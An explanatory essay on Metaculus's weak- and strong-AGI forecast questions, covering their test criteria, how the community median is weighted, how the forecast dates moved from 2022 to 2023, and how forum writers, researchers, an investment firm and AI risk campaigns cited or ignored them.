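# Metaculus forecasts of artificial general intelligence, from ChatGPT to the 2023 AI risk statements

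## What did Metaculus ask about AGI, and how was the median calculated?

Metaculus is a public website where people forecast events and earn a score once the outcome is known. Two of its questions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a machine that can do the same range of intellectual work as a person. In the months after OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the forecast dates for these two questions became a common shorthand for how soon AGI might arrive. Each date depends on the tests that the question's author chose to represent AGI and on how Metaculus combines hundreds of separate forecasts into one.

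The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus, according to its *FAQ*, and the site has run since 2015. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.

Anyone can sign up to forecast, and nobody stakes money. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists forecasters' rewards as places on accuracy leaderboards, medals, cash prizes in tournaments and, above all, the satisfaction of being right and contributing to a public resource. Metaculus introduced the medals only in November 2023, with the scoring system described in *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores, new leaderboard*. Before that, forecasters earned Metaculus Points, which rewarded volume as well as accuracy because each additional accurate forecast added to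 the total. A forecast on AGI could earn nothing until the question resolved, which might take decades.

Metaculus asks each participant for a probability and combines the answers. On a betting market, the price of shares implies the probability, and traders with more money can push that price further. Metaculus also differs from an expert survey, in which surveyors choose a group, such as researchers who have published in machine learning, and usually question them once. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and revise their forecast at any time, and the site keeps a record of how accurate they have been.

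### The weak-AGI question

Question 3479, the weak-AGI question, opened on 18 January 2020. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) lists its author only as "Anthony", presumably Anthony Aguirre. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), a reprint filed in March 2023, contains the full text. Its background section cites a survey in which half of AI researchers gave a 50% chance of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth thought the odds would not reach 50% until 2100 or later. The author hoped that Metaculus forecasters could narrow this range.

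To count, a system must do four things, all of which a typical college-educated person could do easily:

- Pass a Turing test, reliably and at the standard set for the Loebner Prize's silver medal. In a Turing test, a judge converses with a machine and with people and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was an annual contest of this kind, and its silver medal would have gone to the first program that fooled the judges in text.
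- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as the WinoGrande dataset. These are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by common sense. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the solver has to work out what is too big.
- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam (a score of 600 out of 800 in 2016). The system must work from images of the exam pages alone, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
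- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

One "single unified software system" has to pass all four. According to the question, the system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or to report its progress and name objects while it plays the game. The author wanted to exclude a set of specialist programs that merely share an interface.

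A direct demonstration settles the question, and so does a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system could pass. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. The date that counts is the day someone first publicly describes the system and its capabilities, even if the ruling comes much later.

The Loebner clause was already awkward by 2023, because the contest had last run in 2019 and had never awarded the silver medal. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), eventually resolved as "Ambiguous". The weak-AGI question requires only a test of the same type, but it doesn't specify the length of the conversation or the number of judges.

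### GPT-4 against the weak-AGI criteria

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The results in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) allow a comparison with two of the four tests.

| Test | Threshold | GPT-4 as reported | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAT mathematics | 75th percentile (600 of 800) | 700 of 800, about the 89th percentile | Score reached, conditions unconfirmed |
| Winograd schemas (WinoGrande) | 90% | 87.5% | Missed by 2.5 points |
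| Turing test, Loebner type | Reliable pass | No result | Not tried |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 24 rooms in under 100 hours | No result | Not tried |

GPT-3.5, the previous model, had scored 590 on the SAT section, just below the required score, while GPT-4 scored well above it. It is less clear whether GPT-4 did so under the question's conditions. The criterion requires images of whole pages, but OpenAI supplied images only for exam questions that needed them. A version of GPT-4 without vision still scored 690, which suggests the model could handle the mathematics, but it is unclear how well it would have read a photographed exam. Outsiders also could not count the SAT exams in the training data, because OpenAI withheld all details of how it built the dataset. The company did no specific training for the exams, but it acknowledged that a minority of exam problems had appeared in training.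 For each exam, it reported the lower of the scores with and without those problems.

OpenAI obtained GPT-4's WinoGrande score from the base model, before the fine-tuning that turned it into an assistant, and included five worked examples in the prompt. For the SAT, it used the fine-tuned model. The two scores therefore come from different versions of GPT-4, while the question requires one system. I think this matters little, since OpenAI found that both versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams.

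The other two tests had no result, and observers disagreed about which was the real obstacle. Matuschak, an independent researcher, wrote in his public notes that a specially fine-tuned GPT-4 could probably already pass the Turing, Winograd and SAT tests. He had doubts about the game because the model responded too slowly for real-time play, though he thought a dedicated machine might solve that. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), posted on the forum LessWrong on 7 May 2023, ranks the Turing test as the hardest of the four because it alone is adversarial. The post's argument is stronger, because a judge, unlike a fixed exam, can search for weak spots. OpenAI listed several in GPT-4: simple reasoning errors, gullibility about obviously false statements, and little knowledge of events after September 2021. Matuschak's optimism is more plausible for WinoGrande, where the gap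 was 2.5 points.

### The strong-AGI question

The January 2020 question had originally applied its four tests to "an artificial general intelligence", without the word "weakly". Some forecasters objected that passing them would fall well short of what most people mean by AGI, and Matthew Barnett, a forecaster on the site, drafted a harder question. It opened on 23 August 2020 as number 5121, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). The market site Manifold runs a mirror of it under the same criteria, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* reproduces them in full. Here it is enough that "at least some humans" can complete each task:

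- Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which the participants can send text, images and audio files. The judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants, and to unmask the machine. One demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed.
- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions and with suitable robotic hardware.
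- Answer expert knowledge questions from a dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75% accuracy in every subject and 90% on average. This is the benchmark known as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in APPS, another benchmark from Hendrycks's group. Only the system's first answer to each problem counts.

The unified-system rule applies again, with model assembly in place of the video game. The question can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts, whichever comes first.

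Hendrycks and colleagues published APPS in May 2021, nine months after the question opened, so someone must have revised these criteria after people had already made forecasts. Metaculus allows administrators to edit a question at any time, though it promises to take great care with resolution terms once forecasting has begun.

GPT-4 was further from meeting this set of criteria. OpenAI reported an MMLU average of 86.4%, close to the required 90%, but no APPS score. On problems from the coding-practice site LeetCode, the model solved 31 of 41 easy ones, 21 of 80 of medium difficulty and 3 of 45 hard ones, which suggests that it was well short of 90% on interview-level problems. The model car task requires a robot, and OpenAI's report includes no robotics results.

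### From many forecasts to one date

A forecaster on either question draws a curve over future dates. Sliders set the position of its peak and its width, and a forecaster with several scenarios in mind can combine up to five curves with different weights. The area under the curve between two dates is the probability that the event falls between them. Forecasters can also leave some probability beyond the end of the scale, around the year 2200, if they think AGI may come very late or never.

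Metaculus merges these curves into the community prediction. According to the *FAQ*, the site keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers the forecasts from oldest (1) to newest (N), and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^(√n), so newer forecasts count for more. Forecasters' track records don't affect the weights. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* describes a separate aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which did weight people by past accuracy, but the site hid it while a question was open. The public AGI dates therefore came from the community prediction.

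Forecasters often quote a rule of thumb, also given in Metaculus's documentation, that about √N new forecasts will shift the overall forecast on a question with N forecasters. The new forecasts can come from new forecasters or from returning ones who update. With 747 forecasters, that means about 27 people.

Under this formula, the newest 27 of 747 forecasts carry about 40% of the weight, though they make up less than 4% of the total. The newest 36 carry half the weight, and the newest 100 about 86%. The middle forecast has roughly one three-thousandth of the weight of the newest, and the older half together accounts for about 0.02%. Suppose the existing community prediction gives a 50% chance of AGI before 2040, and 27 new people all say 80%. The combined figure rises to about 62% (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 80), and the date at which the probability reaches 50% moves earlier. That date therefore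 mostly reflects the hundred or so people who forecast most recently, rather than all 747.

In this system, old forecasts count less over time but are not removed. Metaculus later added a feature that, by default, withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it. For a question open from 2020 to 2200, that is 18 years.

The median date is the point on the combined curve with half the probability before it and half after. AGI can still be unlikely to arrive in the median year itself, as an undated later reading of the strong-AGI question shows. Metaculus then counted 1,499 forecasters, and the median was 4 April 2030. A quarter of the probability lay before 10 October 2026 and another quarter after 18 April 2038, including 1.7% beyond 2199. The 25% between October 2026 and the median works out to about 7% a year, and the 25% between the median and April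 2038 to about 3% a year. On those figures, the chance of an announcement in 2030 was roughly one in twenty, so it would have been wrong to report that "Metaculus predicts AGI in 2030".

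## How did the two medians move between November 2022 and mid-2023?

Both medians moved to much earlier dates. On 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's launch, the weak-AGI median was 2028 and the strong-AGI median was 2040. By spring 2023, they were January 2026 and October 2031. The weak-AGI median had fallen by much more between April and June 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

Hadshar recorded the October figures in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023) to compare Metaculus with a separate forecasting tournament, whose participants stopped updating that day. The blogger Bill Benzon took the next reading on 9 December 2022, when the median was 30 October 2027, and posted it in New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022). Benzon called it the date of AGI without saying which question it came from, but it must be the weak one. His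 log of readings starts in April 2022, in New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), where he quotes a passage about "weakly general AI" from Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). The passage gave a median of 2033, and Benzon's first reading, a day later, was November 2032. Also, the strong-AGI median was still at 2040 less than six weeks before his December reading.

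*Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023), posted on LessWrong on 24 March 2023, gives rounded figures. *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder, gives more exact figures but has no date. It mentions the Microsoft researchers who saw a "glimpse of AGI" in GPT-4. They published their paper on 22 March 2023, and Lifeboat (2023) reposted the article under the same title on 18 July, so the original appeared between those dates. It most likely appeared in late March or early April, because it gives October 2042 as the weak-AGI median "about a year ago", and that median had left the 2040s by mid-April 2022.

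One more reading, a weak-AGI median of 18 October 2025, is undated. Victor Li noted it when opening the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*

| Date read | Question | Median date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 October 2022 | Weak-AGI | 2028 | Hadshar |
| 31 October 2022 | Strong-AGI | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 9 December 2022 | Weak-AGI | 30 October 2027 | New Savanna |
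| 24 March 2023 | Weak-AGI | A little over two years away (2025) | Leong |
| 24 March 2023 | Strong-AGI | About ten years away (2033) | Leong |
| Between 22 March and 18 July 2023, probably by early April | Weak-AGI | January 2026 | The Decoder |
| Between 22 March and 18 July 2023, probably by early April | Strong-AGI | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Undated | Weak-AGI | 18 October 2025 | *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* |

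The two readings from 2022 put weak AGI in the late 2020s. Leong's and Li's readings put it in 2025, and The Decoder's put it at the start of 2026. No reading dates from January or February 2023, and none can be confidently dated to May, June or July.

The weak-AGI median later moved back. January 2026 passed with the question still open, and some time after mid-May 2026 Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027, within two months of where Benzon had found it in December 2022. The strong-AGI median kept moving gradually earlier. It was 8 November 2030 in that same 2026 reading, and by late 2026 the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* was 15 April 2030.

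### The fall of spring 2022

The weak-AGI median had never been very stable. It started at about 2050 in early 2020, when only about 20 people had made forecasts, dropped to the early 2030s later that year, and climbed to about 2047 by October 2021. In the week before 18 April 2022, it fell to 2033. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, called this the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history.

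Benzon saw the median continue to fall. It was November 2032 at about 2 pm on 19 April, 14 June 2032 before 5 pm that day, and 6 February 2032 early the next morning, a shift of about nine months in sixteen hours. When he checked again on 19 June, it was 9 January 2029, another three years earlier. By 3 July it had moved slightly later, to 21 March 2029.

Alexander pointed to three recent AI results. OpenAI had shown DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and Google had shown PaLM, a large language model. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper had found that developers were training their models inefficiently, and that a fairly small change would give better results for the same computing power. Still, Alexander doubted that these results justified cutting the expected wait from twenty years to ten, because he could think of four or five equally exciting results in the previous decade.

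Alexander also worried that the drop came from an information cascade, in which members of a small group take their views from one another. Many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus also read LessWrong, where the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had just published a despairing post about humanity's chances of surviving AI. The rise in the number of forecasters, from 284 to 354 in about a month, gives this explanation some support. If those 70 newcomers were also the 70 most recent to forecast, Metaculus's recency weighting gave them nearly seven-eighths of the total weight. The median could then have dropped by a decade without any earlier forecaster changing their mind.

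Instead of recovering, the median fell by another three years over the following two months, which makes a passing panic a less likely explanation. During those months DeepMind released Flamingo, a model that answers questions about images, and Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, hold a conversation and control a robot arm. Gato resembled the "single unified software system" in the weak-AGI criteria. New evidence and new forecasters probably both contributed to the fall, but the median alone cannot show how much each did.

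### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, was less technically novel than its reception suggested. *GPT-4* (Robert_AIZI, 2023), a LessWrong summary of what OpenAI had disclosed, describes ChatGPT as a version of GPT-3.5 tuned with human ratings. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 in early 2022. People who followed the field closely enough to forecast it on Metaculus had less to learn from the chatbot than the general public did.

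Nine days after ChatGPT's launch, Benzon checked the median to see whether ChatGPT had "moved the needle". "If so, not by much," he concluded. His previous reading was five months old, too old to isolate ChatGPT's effect, but Hadshar reports that on 31 October the median was some point in 2028. Benzon's December reading was 30 October 2027, so the median had moved two to fourteen months earlier, including any change in November before the launch. Earlier that year, in April, the same median had moved by nine months overnight. Benzon's conclusion holds for the first nine days, though many forecasters had probably not yet returned to the question. Matthew Barnett, who had drafted the strong-AGI question, conceded a bet about short timelines around the time of GPT-4's release and said he had changed his mind a few months before, partly because of ChatGPT.

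OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The weak-AGI median fell by roughly two years between the readings on either side of the release, Benzon's and Leong's, which are 105 days apart. The strong-AGI median fell by about seven years between readings almost five months apart.

GPT-4 is an obvious possible cause of part of this change, but ChatGPT's slower effects fall within the same period, as does the February launch of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which turned out to run on GPT-4. In early March, Google presented PaLM-E, a language model that takes in camera images and data from a robot's sensors. PaLM-E is directly relevant to the strong-AGI question, which includes a robotics test.

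A closer but rough comparison comes from the discussion under Robert_AIZI's post, where the commenter hold_my_fish used Metaculus's graphs to estimate by eye where several forecasts stood before and after GPT-4's release. Robert_AIZI counted four out of six that had moved to earlier dates, which suggests a modest shift in the expected direction. hold_my_fish also found GPT-4 close to what they had expected in the days before its release, apart from its ability to handle images. Forecasters who had already expected such a model would have had little reason to change their dates.

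The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, which called for a halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, is dated 22 March 2023 and reached the news about a week later. Leong's reading predates the news coverage, and The Decoder's probably came shortly after it. Between the two readings, the weak-AGI median apparently moved later, from around the middle of 2025 to January 2026, and the strong-AGI median earlier, from about 2033 to October 2031. Leong's rounding could account for most of either change.

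The letter's effect on the forecasts would have been hard to isolate even with daily readings, because it coincided with other AI news. *AI #5*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, covers the letter alongside the Microsoft paper, Google's new chatbot Bard and a *Time* article in which Yudkowsky argued that the letter did not go far enough. The letter could also have moved forecasts in either direction, since an actual pause would have delayed AGI, while the list of signatories might have persuaded some forecasters that AGI was near.

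On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. If The Decoder's article dates from the spring, there is no reading of the medians from the weeks after the statement, so we can't tell whether it affected them.

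### The "25 years within a year"

In The Decoder's figures, the weak-AGI median fell by almost 17 years over the year, from October 2042 to January 2026. The article's summary overstates this change, saying that forecasters expected human-like AI "about 25 years earlier than a year ago". The 25 years are measured from the early 2020 median of 2050, as the body of the article correctly describes.

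Even the 17-year figure depends on a lucky choice of starting point. Benzon's reading of 19 April 2022 was also "about a year" before the article, and the median he recorded was ten years earlier than October 2042. The two readings are consistent, because the October 2042 one comes from just before the spring 2022 fall and Benzon's comes from a few days into it.

| Starting point | Weak-AGI median then | Fall to January 2026 |
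| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2020 (The Decoder) | 2050 | 24 to 25 years |
| Later in 2020 (Astral Codex Ten) | 2033 | 7 to 8 years |
| Spring 2022, before the fall (The Decoder) | October 2042 | Almost 17 years |
| 19 April 2022 (New Savanna) | November 2032 | Almost 7 years |
| 31 October 2022 (Hadshar) | 2028 | 2 to 3 years |
| 9 December 2022 (New Savanna) | 30 October 2027 | Under 2 years |

The median had therefore fallen by 14 or 15 of the 17 years by the end of October 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

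The median on the strong-AGI question went from mid-2057 to October 2031, so the claim that it fell 25 years in a year is accurate. This fall was split more evenly before and after ChatGPT's launch, with about 17 of the nearly 26 years coming before 31 October 2022 and about nine after it.

The falls in the two medians after ChatGPT were large relative to the remaining wait, though they look small in calendar years because the forecast dates were already closer. The strong-AGI median went from about 35 years away in spring 2022 to about 18 at the end of October, and to between eight and nine by the following spring, so the wait roughly halved both before and after ChatGPT's release. The weak-AGI wait fell from about 20 years to between five and six, and then to less than three. Half a year of each later reduction is due to the passage of time.

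### Straight lines through the strong-AGI median

In a reply to Leong, the LessWrong user Gabe M plotted the strong-AGI median against the date on which Metaculus had shown it, and fitted a straight line. The line showed the median moving 5.5 years earlier per calendar year. Gabe M extended it to find when the median would equal the current date, and got 9 October 2025. An earlier download of the data had given a rate of 6.5 years per year and a meeting date about four months sooner. Using only the data from 2022 onwards gave 16 years per year and a meeting date of 31 October 2023.

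If the median is W years away and falls by s years per year, the gap closes at s + 1 years per year, because the calendar also moves forward, and it reaches zero after W/(s + 1) years. With W at ten and s at 16, that takes about seven months from Leong's post, which leads to late October 2023. With s at 5.5, the same calculation gives the autumn of 2024. Gabe M's result is a year later because the first line fitted badly. On 24 March 2023 it ran through about 2040, although the actual median was near 2033. The second line fits the readings much better, passing close to 2040 on 31 October 2022 and 2033 on 24 March 2023.

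Gwern, a writer well known on LessWrong for essays on AI scaling, noted that the median had drifted later throughout 2021 and then dropped "like a stone" from around December. The timing puzzled gwern because plenty of evidence had come out during 2021 that larger models kept getting better, which should have brought the median closer. The obvious triggers for a drop, such as Chinchilla, PaLM and DALL-E 2, came only in the spring of 2022.

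Another user, dsj, replied that the data were too noisy to date the break to a particular month, since some forecasts made in early 2022 gave later dates than those made at the end of 2021. dsj suggested that if something had happened around then, it might have been chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a language model to write out its reasoning step by step. A later break fits the other readings better. According to The Decoder, the strong-AGI median was still at mid-2057 about a year before its article, and the weak-AGI median dropped steeply in April 2022. The upward drift may well have ended in late 2021, as gwern thought, with the real fall starting a few months later.

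dsj also proposed a different shape altogether: one steep step in early 2022, followed by a flat or gently falling line. Anyone who extended that line would get no imminent AGI at all, and dsj's point was that the choice of model can decide the conclusion in advance. As a description of the strong-AGI median, though, the step doesn't work well. A fall from 2040 to 2033 in under five months is neither flat nor gentle.

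Gabe M's second line described the past accurately but failed as a forecast, partly because a median already reflects what forecasters expect. If they had expected to move their date 16 years earlier within a year, they should have moved it immediately. An anonymous commenter in the same thread mentioned a version of this argument, that anyone who updates should "update all the way". A long run of moves in one direction may mean that forecasters react too slowly, which would be a reason to guess somewhat earlier than the median, but it does not establish the rate at which the surprises will continue.

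The question concerns a public announcement, so forecasters can see whether it has happened. Until it happens, they have no reason to put half of their probability in the past, so the median has to stay later than the current date, however fast it has been falling. The line must therefore bend before it reaches the current date, unless AGI arrives.

The trend did not continue at the same rate. Both of Gabe M's dates passed without an announcement that settled the question. The strong-AGI median moved forward by about 18 months between The Decoder's article and late 2026, or roughly five months per year.

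## Who cited the medians, and to argue what?

Researchers, forum writers, a news site and an investment firm cited the medians for quite different purposes. Few explained the tests behind the dates. Neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement cited the medians, although a co-founder of Metaculus helped to found the institute behind the letter.

### One estimate among several

Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, used a Metaculus forecast as one of several estimates of when human-level AI might arrive. He gave the date as 2040, based on 315 forecasters as of November 2022. That date must come from the strong-AGI question, because the weak-AGI median was 2028 at the end of October.

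Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, included the same question in its January 2023 review of published timelines. When Epoch checked the question on 11 October 2022, the median of 314 forecasters was 2039, and together they gave a 29% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 17% chance of a date after 2100. Roser counted 315 forecasters at least three weeks later, so hardly anyone new was joining the question in the weeks before ChatGPT.

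The review separates explicit models from forecasts based on judgement. Eight staff members divided weight among five judgement-based forecasts according to how likely they thought each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated. Metaculus received an average weight of 0.23, with individual answers ranging from 0.14 to 0.40. Samotsvety (2023), a small team with a strong forecasting record, received the largest average weight, 0.40. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra received 0.17, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky 0.12, and a 2022 survey of 738 machine learning researchers 0.08.

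These weights reflect how much the staff trusted each source. Epoch AI explained that most of them knew Metaculus and Samotsvety well and trusted both relatively highly, but that it was unclear how accurate Metaculus users were on long-range AI questions. The review lists the median under "TAI/AGI" without describing the strong-AGI tests. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A machine could assemble the model car and pass the exams without doing that. The review does warn that its sources forecast slightly different things.

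The weighted aggregate of the five judgement-based forecasts had a median of 2045, compared with 2089 for the models. Epoch AI took the gap as a sign that people's overall views drew on information or reasoning missing from the models, probably recent progress in machine learning. The Metaculus forecast supported this argument but was not essential to it.

### A fire alarm for AGI?

On 24 March 2023, Chris Leong cited the medians as a warning. He linked to both questions without describing their criteria, but noted that the dates were for a public announcement and that a system could exist earlier. He found the figures concerning, told readers to check other sources too, and asked whether this was perhaps "the fire alarm".

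The fire alarm metaphor comes from a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. People in a room filling with smoke often stay in their seats because nobody else is moving. An alarm lets them leave together without looking foolish, and Yudkowsky thought this social effect mattered more than the information the alarm conveys. He argued that no comparable event would make it generally acceptable to act as if AGI were close.

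Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, replied that the medians were obviously not an alarm, because most governments didn't know that Metaculus existed or what a prediction market was. Another commenter replying to Leong objected that an alarm keeps buzzing even if everyone in the room is deaf. The response was that LessWrong uses the analogy to talk about the effect on people. The thread also includes a suggestion that governments might take more notice of a YouGov poll of 3 April 2023, in which 46% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race.

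Pace made the stronger argument in this exchange. Most people who saw the medians fall already followed AI forecasts, and even they disagreed about when the alarm had gone off. Greg_Colbourn, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, thought it had first gone off inside DeepMind in 2017, or perhaps inside OpenAI in 2020.

On the same forum, the user titotal countered on 26 March that there would be no AGI within ten years. titotal expected a bubble like the dot-com boom, which would deflate once people saw how poorly deep learning did in fields without enormous datasets. Deep learning would also fail to catch on where mistakes cause serious damage, as with self-driving cars. titotal thought AGI, if it came at all, was decades away and needed new concepts, several orders of magnitude more computing power, or both.

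With the strong-AGI median about ten years away, Metaculus forecasters gave titotal's headline claim roughly even odds. They disagreed more with titotal about what would follow, since titotal expected to wait decades longer. In November 2025, with only a quarter of the ten years gone, another user, Yarrow Bouchard, wrote that the prediction still looked good, though it was too early to judge the bubble. The strong-AGI median has since moved to April 2030, well before titotal's deadline.

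The criteria came up only because Jonathan Yan asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft had already found "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Erich_Grunewald replied by quoting the four tests that the question actually forecasts, whatever its title suggests. David Mathers added that neither question requires a machine that could automate all labour or scientific research. The benchmarks matter little in themselves, and readers were assuming that passing them would coincide with the changes people care about. This is a serious problem for Leong's warning, because passing a set of tests sounds less alarming than reaching "AGI".

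The forum post *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k’s advice* asks whether guidance from the careers charity 80,000 Hours still made sense if AGI was so near. It cites medians of 2038 for strong AGI and eleven years earlier for weak AGI, which are consistent with Metaculus forecasts from the winter of 2022–23. The post also notes that this gap is hard to reconcile with another Metaculus forecast, which put superintelligence about ten months after the first AGI, because a superintelligent machine should easily pass the strong-AGI tests. One commenter agreed that the forecasts were inconsistent and rejected the whole exercise, arguing that nobody had shown crowd forecasts to be valid over such periods for an event with no base rate. Different people answer each Metaculus question, and the site doesn't require their answers to be consistent.

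By September 2025, PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, listed the weak-AGI date first among the estimates on its page *Timelines to AGI*, as a 50% chance by 2027. That wording is more careful than most, although the group also left out the four tests.

### A news story and an investment chart

The Decoder reported the two medians as news and explained more of the criteria than Leong had. It mentioned the SAT paper, the video game, the adversarial Turing test and the car assembly, and said that a single system had to do everything. The article attributed the earlier dates to recent advances, especially in language models, and drew no conclusion about policy.

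The article also makes the weak-AGI question sound much harder than it is. It says the system must manage all the tasks that a typical college graduate finds easy, but the question names only four such tasks. The headline exaggerates further with "human-like AI by 2026", and the text never mentions that a median leaves a 50% chance of a later date.

ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024* (2024) used the forecasts to make an investment case. ARK is an asset manager whose funds hold technology shares, so it benefits when clients believe that AI is advancing faster than expected. Its chart shows the expected wait for a general AI system falling from 80 years to 50, 34, 18 and then 8, and marks the launches of GPT-3, LaMDA 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The data run to 3 January 2024, half a year after the extinction statement.

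The last three figures agree well with the strong-AGI readings from the time. The 80 cannot be such a reading, because ARK labels it an average from before GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, and the strong-AGI question opened only that August. In a note under the chart, ARK says it estimated some of the values from forecasts on "a weaker benchmark", presumably the weak-AGI question, whose median in early 2020 was about 30 years away. ARK therefore converted a wait of roughly 30 years into one of 80, and its notes do not give the method. The fall that forecasters actually recorded on the strong-AGI question, from 35 years to eight, is still large.

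ARK Invest summarised the criteria fairly, except that it left out the programming test. It then drew two projections, one assuming the forecast is "well-tuned" and the other that "forecast error continues". For the second, it treated every past move of the median as an error that would repeat, much as Gabe M did with a straight line. Under the chart, ARK states that forecasts are inherently limited and that the page is not investment advice.

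### How one forecast becomes several

In April 2023 the London AI safety company Conjecture asked its staff when AGI would be built. Conjecture (2023) used the specification from Metaculus's strong-AGI question and the site's sliders to compare the answers with the public forecast, which stood at 2031. Of the 23 respondents, 18 answered this part. Their individual medians ranged from 2027 to 2035, and the most common were 2030 and 2035.

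Maris Sala, who ran the survey, warned that the answers were "probably anchored" to the Metaculus date, meaning that respondents stayed close to a number they had already seen. The warning was sensible, but the results can't confirm it, because people who had reached similar views on their own would also have given dates near 2031. Only a comparison group that had not seen the Metaculus date could have distinguished the two explanations. The staff were also an unusual group, with a median probability of 70% that humans would fail to control advanced AI and suffer extinction or something similarly permanent as a result.

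Suppose the 18 people's own views averaged 2041, and each moved halfway towards the Metaculus date of 2031 after seeing it. The survey would then report an average of 2036. A reader would conclude that the two forecasts, five years apart, roughly agreed, although the staff's own views averaged ten years later than the Metaculus date. A larger survey would not help, because an error in the date they all saw would stay in the average, even though individual errors tend to cancel out as more people answer.

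Separate forecasts can also share people and definitions. Epoch AI notes that Samotsvety chose its members partly for their performance on Metaculus, and Samotsvety based its definition of AGI on a Metaculus question. Samotsvety and Metaculus together had 63% of the weight in the judgement-based average. If some of the same people contributed to both, the average counted their opinions twice. Cotra's personal forecast came from an updated version of her model, which had the largest weight in the other half of the review.

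When Guy Raveh, a commenter on the forum, dismissed the Metaculus dates as no more informative than a coin flip, Vasco Grilo replied that Epoch AI had given them a weight of 0.23, more than it gave Cotra, Karnofsky or the expert survey. Epoch's staff had based that weight largely on their existing trust in Metaculus, so it was not independent evidence that Metaculus was reliable. Grilo also cited accuracy scores, which are better evidence.

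### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), neither cites Metaculus nor forecasts when AGI will arrive. To support its claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", the institute cited Microsoft's paper on GPT-4 and OpenAI's technical report, both of which describe what an existing model could do.

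The supporting documents do not cite the medians either. In Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), published on 31 March, the institute wrote that it assumed AGI was "possible and sooner than many expected". The fall in the medians was evidence for this claim, but the institute did not use it. Its brief for governments, Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), relies on the 2022 survey of AI researchers, nearly half of whom gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad". That figure concerns the risk from advanced AI rather than its timing, and the brief gives no date for AGI.

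The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cites a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, but it mentions neither Metaculus nor a timeline. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, led the group that created two of the benchmarks in the strong-AGI question's criteria. The Future of Life Institute supported the extinction statement but had no part in developing it, according to the institute's *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023).

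Neither appeal needed a date for AGI. The letter argued that laboratories were racing to build systems they could not control, which would be a reason to pause whether AGI was five years away or thirty. Citing a Metaculus date might even have weakened the letter by starting an argument about whether the forecasting questions used the right tests for AGI, which included assembling a model Ferrari and playing an Atari game.

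### Aguirre's two roles

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of both Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, connects the forecasts to the letter. An undated biography, Normandie pour la Paix's *Anthony Aguirre*, lists him as both president of Metaculus and the institute's executive vice-president and head of policy and strategy. He later became the institute's executive director. In a February interview on the podcast AXRP (2025), he called that job "pretty much full-time" and named Metaculus among his "other hats".

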